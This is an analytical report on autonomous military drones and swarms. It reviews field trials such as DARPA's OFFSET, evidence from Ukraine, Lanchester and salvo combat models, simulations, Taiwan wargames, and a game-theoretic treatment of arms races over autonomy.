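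Autonomy most clearly saves money on equipment with FPVs, where a $100 module would cut the cost of a hit by about a quarter to a third. The larger saving may be in personnel. RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a guest commentary, argues that human attention limits how many drones an army can use, and that letting one person control several would remove the limit. At 15 minutes a sortie, Jajcay's pilot could have made at most about 1.7 hits an hour. Machine guidance would have raised that to around three. Supervising five guided drones at once would have raised it to perhaps fifteen, if scouts found enough targets, without changing the cost of drones per hit.

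## Swarm trials and field tests

One person supervising several guided drones could fly far more sorties than a pilot with one, even if the drones never communicated with each other. In a swarm, the drones also coordinate. In an American trial in 2021, a single operator ran 174 robots at once. Later tests with live explosives have used only a handful of drones, and the published results provide little evidence of how a swarm would perform against an enemy who jams it and shoots back.

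### What coordination could add

The most obvious benefit is that a swarm needs fewer pilots. Goncharuk (2025), in *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, cites a Ukrainian drone soldier who said training a new pilot to a basic level takes at least three months. Goncharuk runs a company that develops autonomous systems, but Ukrainian officers also complain of a pilot shortage.

Drones that arrive together are also harder to stop. If a gun crew needs ten seconds to shoot down a drone and each drone is in range for thirty seconds, the crew can destroy eight drones that come a minute apart, but only three if all eight come at once. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary, similarly argues that dozens of drones could quickly use up the ammunition of Arena, a Russian system that shoots down weapons approaching an armoured vehicle.

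Drones can arrive together by following a timetable. Russia's planners already send Shaheds on overlapping paths without the drones needing to communicate. Drones in light shows also follow routes programmed beforehand. RUSI notes that popular images of Chinese swarms attacking Taiwan sometimes come from such shows.

Drones gain more from communicating when the plan goes wrong. Suppose six drones attack three vehicles, each drone has a 50% chance of being lost on the way, and every survivor hits the vehicle it attacks. The table shows the average number of vehicles hit.

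| How the drones choose their targets | Vehicles hit, out of 3 |
|---|---|
| Six drones, each choosing at random | 2.0 |
| Six drones, two assigned to each vehicle before launch | 2.25 |
| Six drones, with the survivors sharing out the vehicles | 2.5 |
| Eight drones, assigned before launch | 2.5 |

At these odds, reassigning targets in flight is worth about as much as two extra drones. With $500 FPVs, it may be simpler to send the extra two. Coordination is worth more if the drones are expensive, or if pilots are scarcer than drones. It is also worth more when the targets' locations are unknown before launch, because operators can't assign targets in advance, and drones that choose their own without communicating will sometimes attack the same vehicle.

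### How a swarm divides the work

To divide up tasks, the drones need rough estimates of their own and each other's positions, a common task list, a rule for deciding which drone takes each task, and a radio link to exchange this information.

In the simplest arrangement, a central computer assigns the tasks. If that computer fails or loses contact, the operator can no longer command the swarm. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes the 174-robot swarm, acknowledges that the swarm's software had this weakness.

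Alternatively, the drones can assign tasks among themselves. One common method is an auction, in which each drone bids on a task according to how well placed it is to do it. The same team tested one company's version at Fort Benning, which let robots that had lost contact with the operator receive tasks through other robots. For searching an area, *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a method in which each robot compares where the swarm has been with where the operator wants it to look, and moves to reduce the difference. The swarm does at least as well as a single robot would.

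All these methods depend on radio, whereas a drone with terminal guidance can fly its last stretch without it. A swarm under heavy jamming may break up into drones working alone. They might still hit their targets, but their operator would lose the benefit of coordination when it was most useful.

### One operator and 174 robots

The most detailed published results from swarm trials come from OFFSET, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2017 to 2021. It aimed to give small infantry units large teams of air and ground robots for fighting in cities. Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN each built a swarm from small commercial machines. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) reports that the two teams together fielded more than 300 machines in November 2021, in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an army base on the Kentucky-Tennessee border.

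The robots had to search the town, find a high-value target and secure it. Printed codes stood for people, bombs and clues. Small radio beacons beside some of them could disable a robot that came too close.

Northrop's operator used a laptop and mouse to draw areas and routes on a map and choose a task for each. At the start of one run, the operator sent out every available robot with fourteen drawn shapes and nine commands. In another run, 100 robots found 600 codes in about twenty minutes. By the end of the event, the operator was running 174 robots at once.

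Raytheon's commander wore a virtual reality headset and gave similar orders, such as to inspect the outside of a building. A central program chose which drones would go, and the drones planned their own routes. C4ISRNet's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that one person controlled 130 real and 30 simulated drones this way. Julie Adams, a roboticist on the team, told Oregon State University that the commander selects a play and adjusts it, like a quarterback in American football.

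These results contradict a 2007 study, cited by RUSI, that concluded one person could supervise at most five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy. The study was wrong about searching a town, because an operator who assigns areas makes about as many decisions for a hundred drones as for ten.

But the swarms were less capable once they had to do more than search. Northrop's ground robots couldn't judge their position accurately enough to drive through doorways, so the team took part mainly in reconnaissance and did little in the raid that followed. When one robot failed at a task, another had to take over, and a series of failures could force the commander to rethink the mission. Vehicles packed into a small launch area also blocked one another, partly because satellite positioning wasn't precise enough to let them start close together (Brown, 2023, *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET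 CCAST Swarm*). At the front, a street full of waiting drones would be an easy artillery target.

### How hard the operators worked

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the strain on Raytheon's two commanders. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm turned the readings into a workload score. Of 12,181 scores, 3.2 percent counted as overload, which is about 43 minutes out of 22.5 hours if the scores were evenly spaced.

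The workload measurement has several weaknesses. The commanders couldn't wear eye trackers under their headsets, so the researchers used an average from an existing model for visual workload. Visual effort is probably a large part of watching a hundred symbols in virtual reality, and an average can't show when it peaked. The noise meter also failed repeatedly. The score may therefore have missed some moments of overload, though the commanders' own workload ratings were also mostly low to moderate.

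Both commanders had been part of the project since 2017, so they knew the system far better than an ordinary soldier. The researchers also assumed that the commander would have a fast, reliable data link near the battle, but drones lost contact whenever something blocked their line of sight to the base station. Communications also failed during some shifts even though no enemy was interfering with them.

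The ratio of one operator to 174 robots also leaves out the rest of the team. Northrop's operator took direction from a swarm commander. An engineer monitored the robots' condition, an officer ran field operations, eight or nine people handled support and safety, and a network specialist helped with the radios. The whole team was 13 or 14 people, which is about 13 robots per person.

Some of these people were there for safety and wouldn't be needed in war, but others would be, and might need more help. Raytheon's drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery, and one of its shifts used 71 real drones. Keeping them all in the air would have taken almost 300 battery changes an hour. One-way attack drones don't come back for new batteries, but someone has to carry them forward and arm them. RUSI likewise reports that in Ukraine, drivers and specialists in communications, explosives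 and electronic warfare support each pilot.

Even 13 robots per person would be a large improvement on an FPV crew. But that result comes from searching, and attacking requires a different kind of attention. Northrop's robots found 600 codes in twenty minutes, an average of one every two seconds. If a person had to look at each for ten seconds before allowing an attack, checking them all would take 100 minutes. The robots in the trial could act on the codes automatically because each matched an entry in a list, but soldiers hidden under trees carry no such codes. An army could reduce the checking by letting the drones discard most detections or attack without approval. Attacking without approval would make the swarm an autonomous weapon, and OFFSET did not test how reliably real drones would tell soldiers from civilians.

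### Smaller tests with real weapons

Britain held its own trial in January 2021. Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, says that three operators flew 20 fixed-wing drones of five types, carrying six kinds of payload. That is about seven drones per operator. Forces News reports that the drones made more than 220 flights in two weeks. The UK government says that in 2025 a single operator controlled three air and ground vehicles that detected and classified threats.

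DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) describes a January 2026 test at Camp Blanding in Florida, in which one operator launched four explosive-armed FPV drones at a column of inflatable tanks. A "leader" drone guided the other three to their targets, which exploded almost simultaneously. The test was part of Swarm Forge, a flagship project in Hegseth's AI strategy. An official called it the first of its kind on American soil but did not specify whether the drones had used AI. Auterion (2026), which supplied software for the test, reports three drones and three targets and calls it a global first.

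Auterion also says that soldiers with no piloting experience flew coordinated attacks after two hours' training at an American exercise. In one simulated attack, a person marked four light vehicles on a screen and the drones flew to them without further help. This is terminal guidance used on several drones at once, which could save a good deal of piloting time.

The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes a harder search problem, over woodland on Salisbury Plain in southern England. For three weeks, Australian, American and British soldiers flew up to six drones at a time, compared with two in earlier exercises. Software divided each area among the drones, which scanned it and sent back pictures, and the soldiers' corrections helped retrain the recognition models. It rained almost throughout, so this was a better test of the drones in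 bad weather than OFFSET's last experiment, where rain forced the Raytheon team indoors for a day to practise with simulated robots.

In November 2026 the US Army tried launching drones from a ground vehicle at Grafenwöhr in Germany. According to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army launches drones from an unmanned ground vehicle in live-fire test* (2026), one drone marked the target with smoke, and the drones from the vehicle then struck it autonomously. In a separate strike, soldiers flew an ordinary FPV drone at a target. The article gives neither the number of drones nor a hit rate, so it doesn't allow a useful comparison of the two methods.

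| Trial | Vehicles at once | Operators | Task and result | Jamming or defences | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, January 2021 | 20 | 3 | Flew representative missions, over 220 flights | Not stated | Dstl, Forces News |
| OFFSET, Northrop, November 2021 | 174 | 1, plus a commander | Searched a mock town, but could not enter buildings | Beacons that disabled robots | *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* |
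| OFFSET, Raytheon, November 2021 | 130, plus 30 simulated | 1 | Searched the same town | Beacons that disabled robots | C4ISRNet, Adams and colleagues |
| Britain, 2025 | 3 | 1 | Detected and classified threats | Not stated | UK government |
| Florida, January 2026 | 3 or 4 | 1 | Blew up inflatable tanks | None reported | DefenseScoop, Auterion |
| Salisbury Plain, 2026 | Up to 6 | Not stated | Searched woodland in rain | None reported | Australian Department of Defence |
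| Grafenwöhr, November 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Struck a target | None reported | Defence Industry Europe |

The swarms have become smaller as the tests have become more realistic. According to RUSI, one ground station controlled 50 drones in 2015, and an American fighter released 100 small ones in 2016. A decade later, the test with live warheads used three or four. Larger armed swarms may still be possible. Safety rules limit what American forces can try at home, and Nathan Ecelbarger, whose association helped run the Florida test, told DefenseScoop that red tape prevents such tests at many bases. But the combined results don't show that one person can direct an attack by 174 armed drones.

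The Pentagon's Replicator programme doesn't show that autonomous systems can work together, because its purpose was to get large numbers of cheap ones to the forces quickly. There is even less evidence about China. Goncharuk writes that Russia and China are already building machines that need no satellite positioning or data links, but he gives no trial results and names no Chinese system.

### Swarms in combat

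DefenseScoop repeats a report that Israel used the first known genuine drone swarm against Hamas in Gaza in 2021, but doesn't give the number of drones or the result. Hamas had little ability to jam drones or shoot them down, so even if the report is right, the case can't show how a swarm would perform against a strong defence.

Ukraine would be a better test. In early 2025, CSIS found only small experiments there and thought full swarms would need substantial advances in algorithms, communications and real-time decision-making. Asia Times reported at about the same time that Ukrainian officials expected to field AI-enabled swarms that year. A 2026 RUSI commentary by Robert Tollast quotes a Ukrainian specialist who called the combat swarm "the holy grail", but it concludes that armies have not used swarms "on any meaningful scale" on Ukraine's battlefields.

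Software that makes groups of drones easier to handle has spread instead, as on the defence ministry's supply flights. Ukrainian crews have also destroyed expensive air defences with small drones launched from uncrewed boats, according to RUSI. Tollast prefers to call such operations "single operator, multi-platform", because they depend on one person directing several vehicles and don't require the vehicles to make joint decisions.

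He thinks the lack of swarms in Ukraine doesn't show that the idea has little value, since much of the benefit comes from this simpler kind of control. For long-range attacks, one team with planning software could direct tens of drones. He cites evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones, sent without such software, are less efficient than smaller ones. That is a good argument for better planning, but it also weakens the case for swarming, because much of the gain would come before launch.

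Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 raid on Russian bombers, is the hardest case to classify. RUSI calls it "swarm-like" and says it used 117 partly autonomous drones. The autopilot and machine vision RUSI describes help each drone fly and aim, but they don't divide targets among the drones. The raid was a surprise attack on parked aircraft, which suited a plan made in advance.

The Russian Molniya drones that flew over Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 show the difference more clearly. They kept radio silence, so even if each could choose a target, they had no evident way to coordinate their choices. Russia seems to have preferred radio silence to coordination, at least for those flights.

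### From the test range to the front

Manufacturers often present a successful test as evidence of how a drone will perform in war. Asia Times reported that the American company Anduril began selling a new autonomous drone after successful tests in Ukraine in October 2024, and that the German company Helsing had set aside almost 4,000 of its AI-equipped HX-2 drones for Ukraine. It said the HX-2 was apparently immune to electronic warfare because it could find and attack a target without a continuous data connection. Asia Times gave no hit rate for either drone.

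The claim about the HX-2 is plausible in a narrow sense, since jamming a drone's link has no effect once the drone no longer needs it. But resistance to jamming doesn't make a drone good at finding targets, which was the weakness a Ukrainian officer saw in battlefield tests of AI-assisted drones.

In November 2026 two German attack drones, apparently from Helsing and its competitor Stark, passed live-fire trials. Höller (2026), in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, reports that this moved them closer to delivery and troop training before the end of the year. Such a trial can establish that a drone flies safely, reaches its target and explodes, but it can't replace a log of every launch at the front. It also measures performance before the enemy has adapted. The Excalibur shell and the GMLRS rocket did well in combat at first, but countermeasures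 then ruined their accuracy.

Ukrainian developers have an advantage in testing. Goncharuk says they refine their systems weekly using feedback from the battlefield, while American companies have few realistic places to test and face heavy paperwork. He recommends more test ranges and competitions. More ranges would help only if the people playing the enemy are free to change their methods between flights.

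### What a capable enemy would change

DefenseMirror's *Leonardo RAF Demo Massive Electronic Attack Using Drone Swarms* describes one of the few trials aimed directly at air defences. The Royal Air Force and the Italian company Leonardo put jammers on several small drones and used them to confuse radars standing in for an enemy's. The jammers worked together, but the drones were remotely piloted. The trial supports using drones to blind radars, much as Azerbaijan's allies did with larger equipment in 2020, but a real battery could have changed its methods and fired back, as Haftar's crews eventually did in Libya.

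OFFSET included losses, and its beacons stopped many of Raytheon's robots before they got far into the town. But the beacons did not move, and a disabled ground robot could drive to a "medic" and return to the mission. An enemy would move and would destroy robots permanently. It would also use decoys to draw the swarm to the wrong place. This could disrupt a swarm more than separately piloted drones, because one drone's mistake can redirect several others.

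The operator would also become a more valuable target. Killing an FPV pilot takes out one drone in the air and perhaps the next few sorties, but killing or cutting off someone who directs twenty drones may take all twenty out of the attack unless they can continue alone or someone else can take over. Ukraine weakened Rubikon by hunting its operators, and the same tactic could weaken a unit faster if it relied on fewer operators. Spare operators and drones that can finish a mission alone would reduce the danger, but the spare operators would offset some of the savings in personnel.

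None of the trials in the table compared a swarm with the same number of drones flown another way. A fair test would give the attackers a fixed number of drones and people and have them attack three times, once with one pilot for each drone, once with a salvo planned in advance, and once with a swarm. The defenders would have jammers, decoys and interceptors, and wouldn't know which attack was coming. If the swarm hit more targets than the planned salvo, the difference would be the value of coordination. If it hit the same number but needed only a third of the people, that would still be a considerable advantage for a country short of soldiers, but it would come from saving labour, not from any new ability to break through a defence.

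## Combat models, simulations and wargames

Analysts can't rerun the war in Ukraine with the guidance software removed, so they have to estimate what autonomy changes through calculations, simulations or wargames. These methods let them change one factor and hold the rest constant. But analysts also have to supply the numbers, and many of the numbers for autonomous weapons are guesses.

### Lanchester's square law

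Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published the best-known equations of combat in 1916. Suppose A and B are the numbers of tanks on two sides, *a* is the rate at which one of A's tanks destroys enemy tanks, and *b* is the rate for one of B's. If every tank can see and shoot every enemy tank, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are firing at it:

dA/dt = −*b* × B

dB/dt = −*a* × A

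The left side of each equation is the change in a force's size per unit of time. Dividing one equation by the other shows that *a* × A² − *b* × B² stays the same throughout the battle, so side A wins if *a* × A² is larger than *b* × B². Under this rule, called the square law, doubling a force's numbers quadruples its strength, while doubling its quality only doubles it.

Suppose 200 tanks fight 100 tanks of the same quality. When the smaller force has lost all its tanks, the larger one still has 173, the square root of 200² − 100². It loses only 27 because it has twice as many guns and spreads the enemy's fire over twice as many targets. To fight to a draw, the smaller force would need tanks four times as effective.

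Lanchester's square law now supports arguments for buying cheap autonomous aircraft in large numbers. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a 2026 report by Burdette and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, recommends that US forces use AI to exploit mass. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* summarises the calculation, in which 300 advanced autonomous jets, each nine times as effective as a drone, fight 950 cheap drones. Since 9 × 300² is 810,000 and 950² is 902,500, the drones win with about 300 left.

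RAND took the nine-to-one figure from the German Me 262 jet and the American P-51 fighter of 1945, and treats it as about the largest advantage in quality a side can expect against a sophisticated enemy. The other side could cancel it with three times as many aircraft. RAND also estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a simple robotic fighter. If so, three robotic fighters would cost about two thirds as much as one J-20.

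Chinese military writers have made a similar argument. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) describes a March 2026 article in the Chinese military's newspaper that cites the square law to argue that swarms of cheap drones could win by outnumbering the enemy. The writers still want people to make the plans and respond to surprises.

If the square law holds, autonomy matters most when it increases the number of drones in the air. Going by Jajcay's log, guidance would give his team 1.6 to 1.9 times as many hits, which under the law is equivalent to having 26 to 38 percent more drones. Software that lets each pilot run two drones instead of one would double the number in the air, provided the army has drones to spare, and that is equivalent to a fourfold gain in quality.

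### Forces that hide and weapons that fire once

The square law assumes that everyone can shoot at everyone. Drones have partly restored this condition, because crews spread along many kilometres of front can attack the same vehicle, and a shared map such as Delta shows them where it is. But armies have responded by spreading out and hiding. Kasapoğlu reports that Ukrainian positions are often 50 metres apart and hold two or three soldiers each, which is 64 to 96 soldiers per mile of front, compared with the 20,000 that was normal in the Napoleonic Wars.

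If crews have to search for their targets, the rate of losses depends on how many targets there are to find as well as how many crews are searching. Each equation then contains both numbers:

dA/dt = −*b* × A × B

dB/dt = −*a* × A × B

Now *a* × A − *b* × B stays the same, so numbers and quality count equally. Under this linear law, RAND's 300 jets have a strength of 9 × 300, or 2,700, against 950 for the drones, and the jets win with 194 left. Which side wins therefore depends on how easily the aircraft find each other. Aircraft with good radars in open sky probably come closer to the square law than infantry in a wood, although a stealthy jet may see a drone long before the drone detects it.

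Dispersion has drawbacks too. According to an article in Small Wars Journal (2026), a six-man team 400 metres from the nearest friendly soldiers can do little against drones, since nobody is close enough to give covering fire or jam them. Each side's effectiveness thus changes with how it deploys, whereas Lanchester treats it as fixed. Kasapoğlu prefers the view of the physicist Andrew Ilachinski, who argued in 1996 that combat is a system of many small groups adapting to one another, and that Lanchester's equations describe it only under narrow conditions. Other researchers are extending the equations. *Modeling drone swarms with a PDE extension of Lanchester's laws* (2026) uses partial differential equations to represent a swarm attacking a layered defence.

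One-way drones cause another difficulty because each can attack only once, whereas a tank can keep firing. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, therefore argues that drones are closer to the anti-ship missiles studied by Wayne Hughes, an American naval researcher. Hughes modelled an attack as a single salvo. The simplest version of his model subtracts the number of missiles the defenders stop from the number that arrive, then divides the result by the hits needed to disable one ship. This gives the number of ships put out of action.

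Suppose five warships can each stop eight missiles, and two hits disable a ship. A salvo of 40 well-aimed missiles achieves nothing, but 50 can disable all five ships. Better guidance that raised the number of well-aimed missiles from 40 to 50 would look decisive, but it would achieve nothing if each ship could stop 12. Hughes found that a weaker, dispersed force could destroy a stronger fleet of fewer ships if it struck effectively first. Davis concludes that armies should stay dispersed until they have suppressed the enemy's drones and sensors, mass briefly to take an objective, and then disperse again.

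### A thousand simulated attacks

*Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (Borsari, 2026, Small Wars Journal) estimates how many drones a brigade would need to stop an armoured force. It compares an ordinary FPV drone costing €1,000 with a military loitering munition costing €35,000.

For each weapon, he multiplied probabilities for whether it works, whether it gets past jamming and interceptors, how well the operator performs, how accurately it strikes, and whether the warhead disables the vehicle. If five such probabilities were each 0.8, the weapon would succeed 33 percent of the time, and raising one of them to 1 would increase that only to 41 percent. Guidance software can improve accuracy and reduce losses to jamming, but it can't make up for a faulty motor or a weak warhead.

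Against ordinary armoured vehicles and an enemy without counter-drone defences, 72 percent of the FPVs hit and 50 percent disable the target. Of the loitering munitions, 91 percent hit and about 80 percent disable it. Against a strong enemy, whose vehicles have extra protection and whose jammers and guns cover them, the average chance of disabling a vehicle falls to 0.19 for the FPV and 0.47 for the munition. (One sentence in the article gives different proportions, but these are the values in its annex.)

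Borsari then simulated campaigns of 1,000 attacks with each weapon. He varied the chance of success around its average, since conditions differ from one campaign to the next. He varied it more for the FPV because FPVs are generally less standardised and less reliable.

| | FPV | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles disabled per 1,000 attacks, weak enemy | 433–566 | 774–843 |
| Vehicles disabled per 1,000 attacks, strong enemy | 140–244 | 430–507 |
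| Average chance of disabling a vehicle, strong enemy | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Cautious value for planning, strong enemy | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Weapons needed to disable 450 vehicles | about 3,200 | about 1,020 |
| Cost of those weapons | €3.2 million | €35.8 million |

The ranges run from an unfavourable campaign to a favourable one. He expects a campaign to beat the cautious values nine times out of ten. With the average values instead, 450 vehicles would take about 2,370 FPVs or 960 munitions.

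Borsari presents the munition's narrow range of results as an advantage for planners, but his simulation doesn't provide independent evidence that the munition is more predictable than FPV drones. Most of the wider spread in the FPV results comes from the variation he assumed. With a fixed 0.19 chance of disabling a vehicle per attack, 1,000 FPV attacks would nearly always disable between 165 and 215 vehicles.

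The difference in cost is much more robust to errors in Borsari's estimates. Disabling the same number of vehicles costs eleven times as much with munitions as with FPVs. For the two to cost the same, the munition's price would have to fall to about €3,100, or the FPV's chance of success to little more than 1 percent. Borsari's case for the munition depends on transport and people. A Marine unit on a remote Pacific island would have to bring in three times as many FPVs as munitions and fly three times as many sorties. At 15 minutes each, 3,200 FPV sorties would take 800 hours of piloting, compared with about 255 hours for the munitions.

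The number of FPVs needed is far less certain. Borsari estimated his inputs from interviews, public reports and combat footage, and describes them as illustrative. Ukrainian special operators also showed him data on heavily modified Russian assault vehicles, which took an average of 10 to 15 FPVs each to disable. That is a success rate of 7 to 10 percent, at most about half his average. At that rate, disabling 450 vehicles would take 4,500 to 6,750 FPVs. The modified vehicles may have been better protected than the ones he had in mind, but the estimate depends heavily on the success rate.

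The two weapons differ in much more than autonomy, so comparing them can't show what software adds. Applying the same chain to the FPV with and without guidance could give an estimate. If guidance raised the FPV's average chance by 1.6 to 1.9 times, as Jajcay's log suggests, 450 vehicles would take about 1,250 to 1,480 drones instead of 2,370, or roughly 900 to 1,100 fewer. This assumes that a gain estimated from one team's sorties also holds against a strong enemy's armour. A model can identify which inputs matter most and whether a conclusion survives errors in them, but the analyst has to supply the size of the gain from guidance.

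### Wargames over Taiwan

In a wargame, people command both sides, so the enemy can react. In November 2025 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, ran one about submarine drones with a range of over 1,000 kilometres in a war over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. Garlauskas (2026), who directed the game, describes it in *Aquatic Tiger*. Former American officials and officers, scholars and industry experts formed an American team, a Chinese team and a control team that decided the outcome of each move.

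AI controlled the drones because a vehicle that has to stay submerged and hidden can rarely communicate, which made remote piloting impractical. This makes the game more relevant to autonomy than most drone studies. The alternative was crewed attack submarines, which are much more capable, but the American team had few and didn't want to risk them at the northern end of the Taiwan Strait.

In the first turn, China tried to force all ships and aircraft bound for Taiwan to go to the mainland for inspection. The submarine drones monitored this, but other sensors produced better pictures to publish, and China didn't change its plans. In the second turn, a Chinese frigate sank a Taiwanese coast guard ship and was then sunk, apparently by a torpedo or an underwater drone. The Chinese team assumed the Americans were responsible and declared a blockade.

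After open fighting began in the third turn, China destroyed submarine drones in the shallow Taiwan Strait faster than new ones could arrive. In the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, swarms of the drones sank Chinese surface ships. The war was still escalating when the game ended. Garlauskas reports that the drones were useful but not decisive. He also suggests that drones launched from Taiwan's west coast would do better in the Taiwan Strait, because they wouldn't have to pass through its narrow entrances.

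The result depended heavily on the judgments of the control team, which ruled that a single drone's small warhead would do only limited damage to a large ship. The leader of the American team later thought this might have undervalued what many drones could do together, for instance as a moving minefield. The players also did little to coordinate the drones with each other or with other forces. Albacore, which makes such vehicles, helped pay for the game, but its staff took no part in writing the report, and the conclusion does little to promote its products.

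The bigger limitation is that the teams played the game only once. CSIS played its own Taiwan invasion game 24 times. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian 2023) reports that the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion in most scenarios, but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of troops. Repeating a game under different assumptions helps analysts see which assumptions change the winner. They could study autonomy the same way, by playing several games with piloted drones and several with autonomous ones.

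Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026), in *Hellscape for Taiwan*, calculated the effect of a single raid. Their study for the Center for a New American Security proposes that Taiwan attack an invasion fleet in four layers, starting 80 kilometres from its coast. They expect China to jam communications and satellite navigation, so the weapons in the outer layer would have to navigate by themselves and attack any ship they met. These weapons would select their targets autonomously, but in waters where most ships would belong to the invasion fleet.

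They estimate that 100 drones similar to the Shahed and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles would damage about 10 ships. The drones alone would probably hit two or three. On these figures, each missile is about five to seven times as likely to hit as each drone, partly because the drones force the ships to use up their interceptors. China has more than 140 major warships, so Taiwan would need many such raids. They cite an estimate that Taiwan's industry could build only about 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, which makes production as much of a constraint as guidance.

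### Countermeasures that stand still

Earlier simulations gave swarms a much larger role. Asia Times reported that in work by RAND and the US Air Force in 2020, drones that shared data by laser were essential to an American victory in a war over Taiwan. *Operating Low-Cost, Reusable Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Contested Environments* (Hamilton and Ochmanek, 2020), another RAND study, argued that outsiders should not be able to disrupt such a network because it doesn't depend on anything outside itself. Radio jammers can't block a laser beam, which gives the argument some support, but cloud and smoke can, and interceptors can destroy the drones that relay the data. An enemy that had fought the network once would try to exploit these weaknesses. In the Atlantic Council's game, the possible countermeasures included modified fishing gear, nets and cheap ships used as shields.

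Borsari acknowledges that his model also holds countermeasures largely constant. Suppose the brigade's FPVs start at his cautious value of 0.14 vehicles destroyed per drone, and Russian-style adaptation halves it after the first 225 vehicles. Destroying those vehicles takes about 1,600 drones, and destroying the remaining 225 takes about 3,200, for a total of 4,800. A stockpile of 3,200 would run out with about 110 vehicles still to destroy. Several weapons in Ukraine have lost more than half their accuracy to countermeasures.

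A fixed defence can also make piloted drones look worse than they are. A model that uses the jamming and radios of 2023 would overstate what autonomous guidance adds today, because piloted drones have since become harder to jam. But a model based on guidance software that loses track of vehicles among trees will underrate a later version that doesn't. Analysts could reduce both errors by letting each side change its equipment during the simulation, but they would then have to guess how quickly each adapts.

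*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) came closer than most studies to comparing autonomy with remote control. The researchers adapted a commercial tabletop game in which an American company fights a Russian one, adding some robot combat vehicles that people steered remotely and others that were fully autonomous. They had to write the combat statistics for both, so their rules determined how capable the autonomous vehicles were.

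Playing the game raised the question of whether commanders would consider robots too precious to lose, which equations leave out (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks are too expensive to lose*, 2021). Commanders who held their robots back would give up some of the advantage that a square-law calculation attributes to numbers, because the calculation assumes that the whole force fights.

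Live exercises use real soldiers and equipment, but they can be just as one-sided. At Hedgehog 2025, a NATO exercise in Estonia, about ten Ukrainian drone specialists notionally destroyed 17 armoured vehicles and made 30 other strikes in roughly half a day, according to Kasapoğlu. The attacking force moved as though the drones couldn't see it. The result is a serious warning about NATO's training but a poor estimate of what those drones would do to troops who had learned to hide from them.

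Analysts often use the results of small engagements as inputs to models of whole campaigns. According to the Dupuy Institute, the military historian Trevor Dupuy doubted that models built this way could capture friction, the accumulation of delays, mistakes and confusion in war. Errors can also compound from one model to the next. If an analyst overstates the effect of autonomy by 30 percent in each of three models, covering single attacks, battles and the campaign, the final estimate could be more than twice as large as it should be.

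## How the size and duration of the advantage change an arms race

A government could not decide whether to adopt autonomy just by knowing exactly how much it adds in battle. It would also have to consider what its rival will do and how long either side could stay ahead. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to combine these factors. The same weapon can start an arms race, leave two states wary of each other, or not be worth fielding at all, depending in large part on how long a rival takes to copy it.

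### A game with two states

Suppose two hostile states each decide whether to field autonomous weapons. Adopting them lowers a state's payoff by *c*, which covers spending, accidents, and the risk that commanders lose control. If only one state adopts, it gains *b* and its rival loses *l*. If both adopt, their advantages cancel out and each is left with −*c*. The table shows one state's payoffs, and the other's are symmetric.

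| | Rival holds back | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0 | −*l* |
| State adopts | *b* − *c* | −*c* |

A state that expects its rival to hold back will adopt only if *b* is greater than *c*. A state that expects its rival to adopt will follow only if *l* is greater than *c*. This gives three main cases:

- If *b* and *l* are both above *c*, each state adopts whatever it expects the other to do. Both end up at −*c*, although both would have preferred zero. This is the prisoner's dilemma.
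- If *l* is above *c* but *b* is below it, each state wants to do what the other does. Mutual restraint is stable while each trusts the other to keep to it, but so is mutual adoption. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt.
- If both are below *c*, neither state has a reason to adopt.

(If only *b* is above *c*, a state wants the weapon only while its rival lacks it.)

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) used the first two games to explain why states that would all accept the existing order still arm against each other. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis argued that the strongest force behind it is the fear of being exploited, which is *l* in this game.

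### Lags of six, three and one months

To add time to the game, let *L* be the copying lag in months, and suppose that *b* = 2*L*, *l* = 2*L* + 5 and *c* = 8. Each month of lead then adds 2 to the leader's gain and 2 to the other side's loss. The extra 5 represents harm that doesn't depend on the lag, such as losses to a surprise attack and the expense of catching up quickly. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

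| Copying lag | *b* | *l* | Adopting alone | Holding back while the rival adopts | Both adopting | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 | 17 | +4 | −17 | −8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 months | 6 | 11 | −2 | −11 | −8 | Assurance game |
| 1 month | 2 | 7 | −6 | −7 | −8 | No race |

With these values, the prisoner's dilemma begins at lags above four months, and the race disappears below a month and a half. Between the two, a state does better to hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too, and a longer lag requires more confidence. The state must think the chance of its rival adopting is below 80 percent at a two-month lag, 40 percent at three months, and 20 percent at three and a half months.

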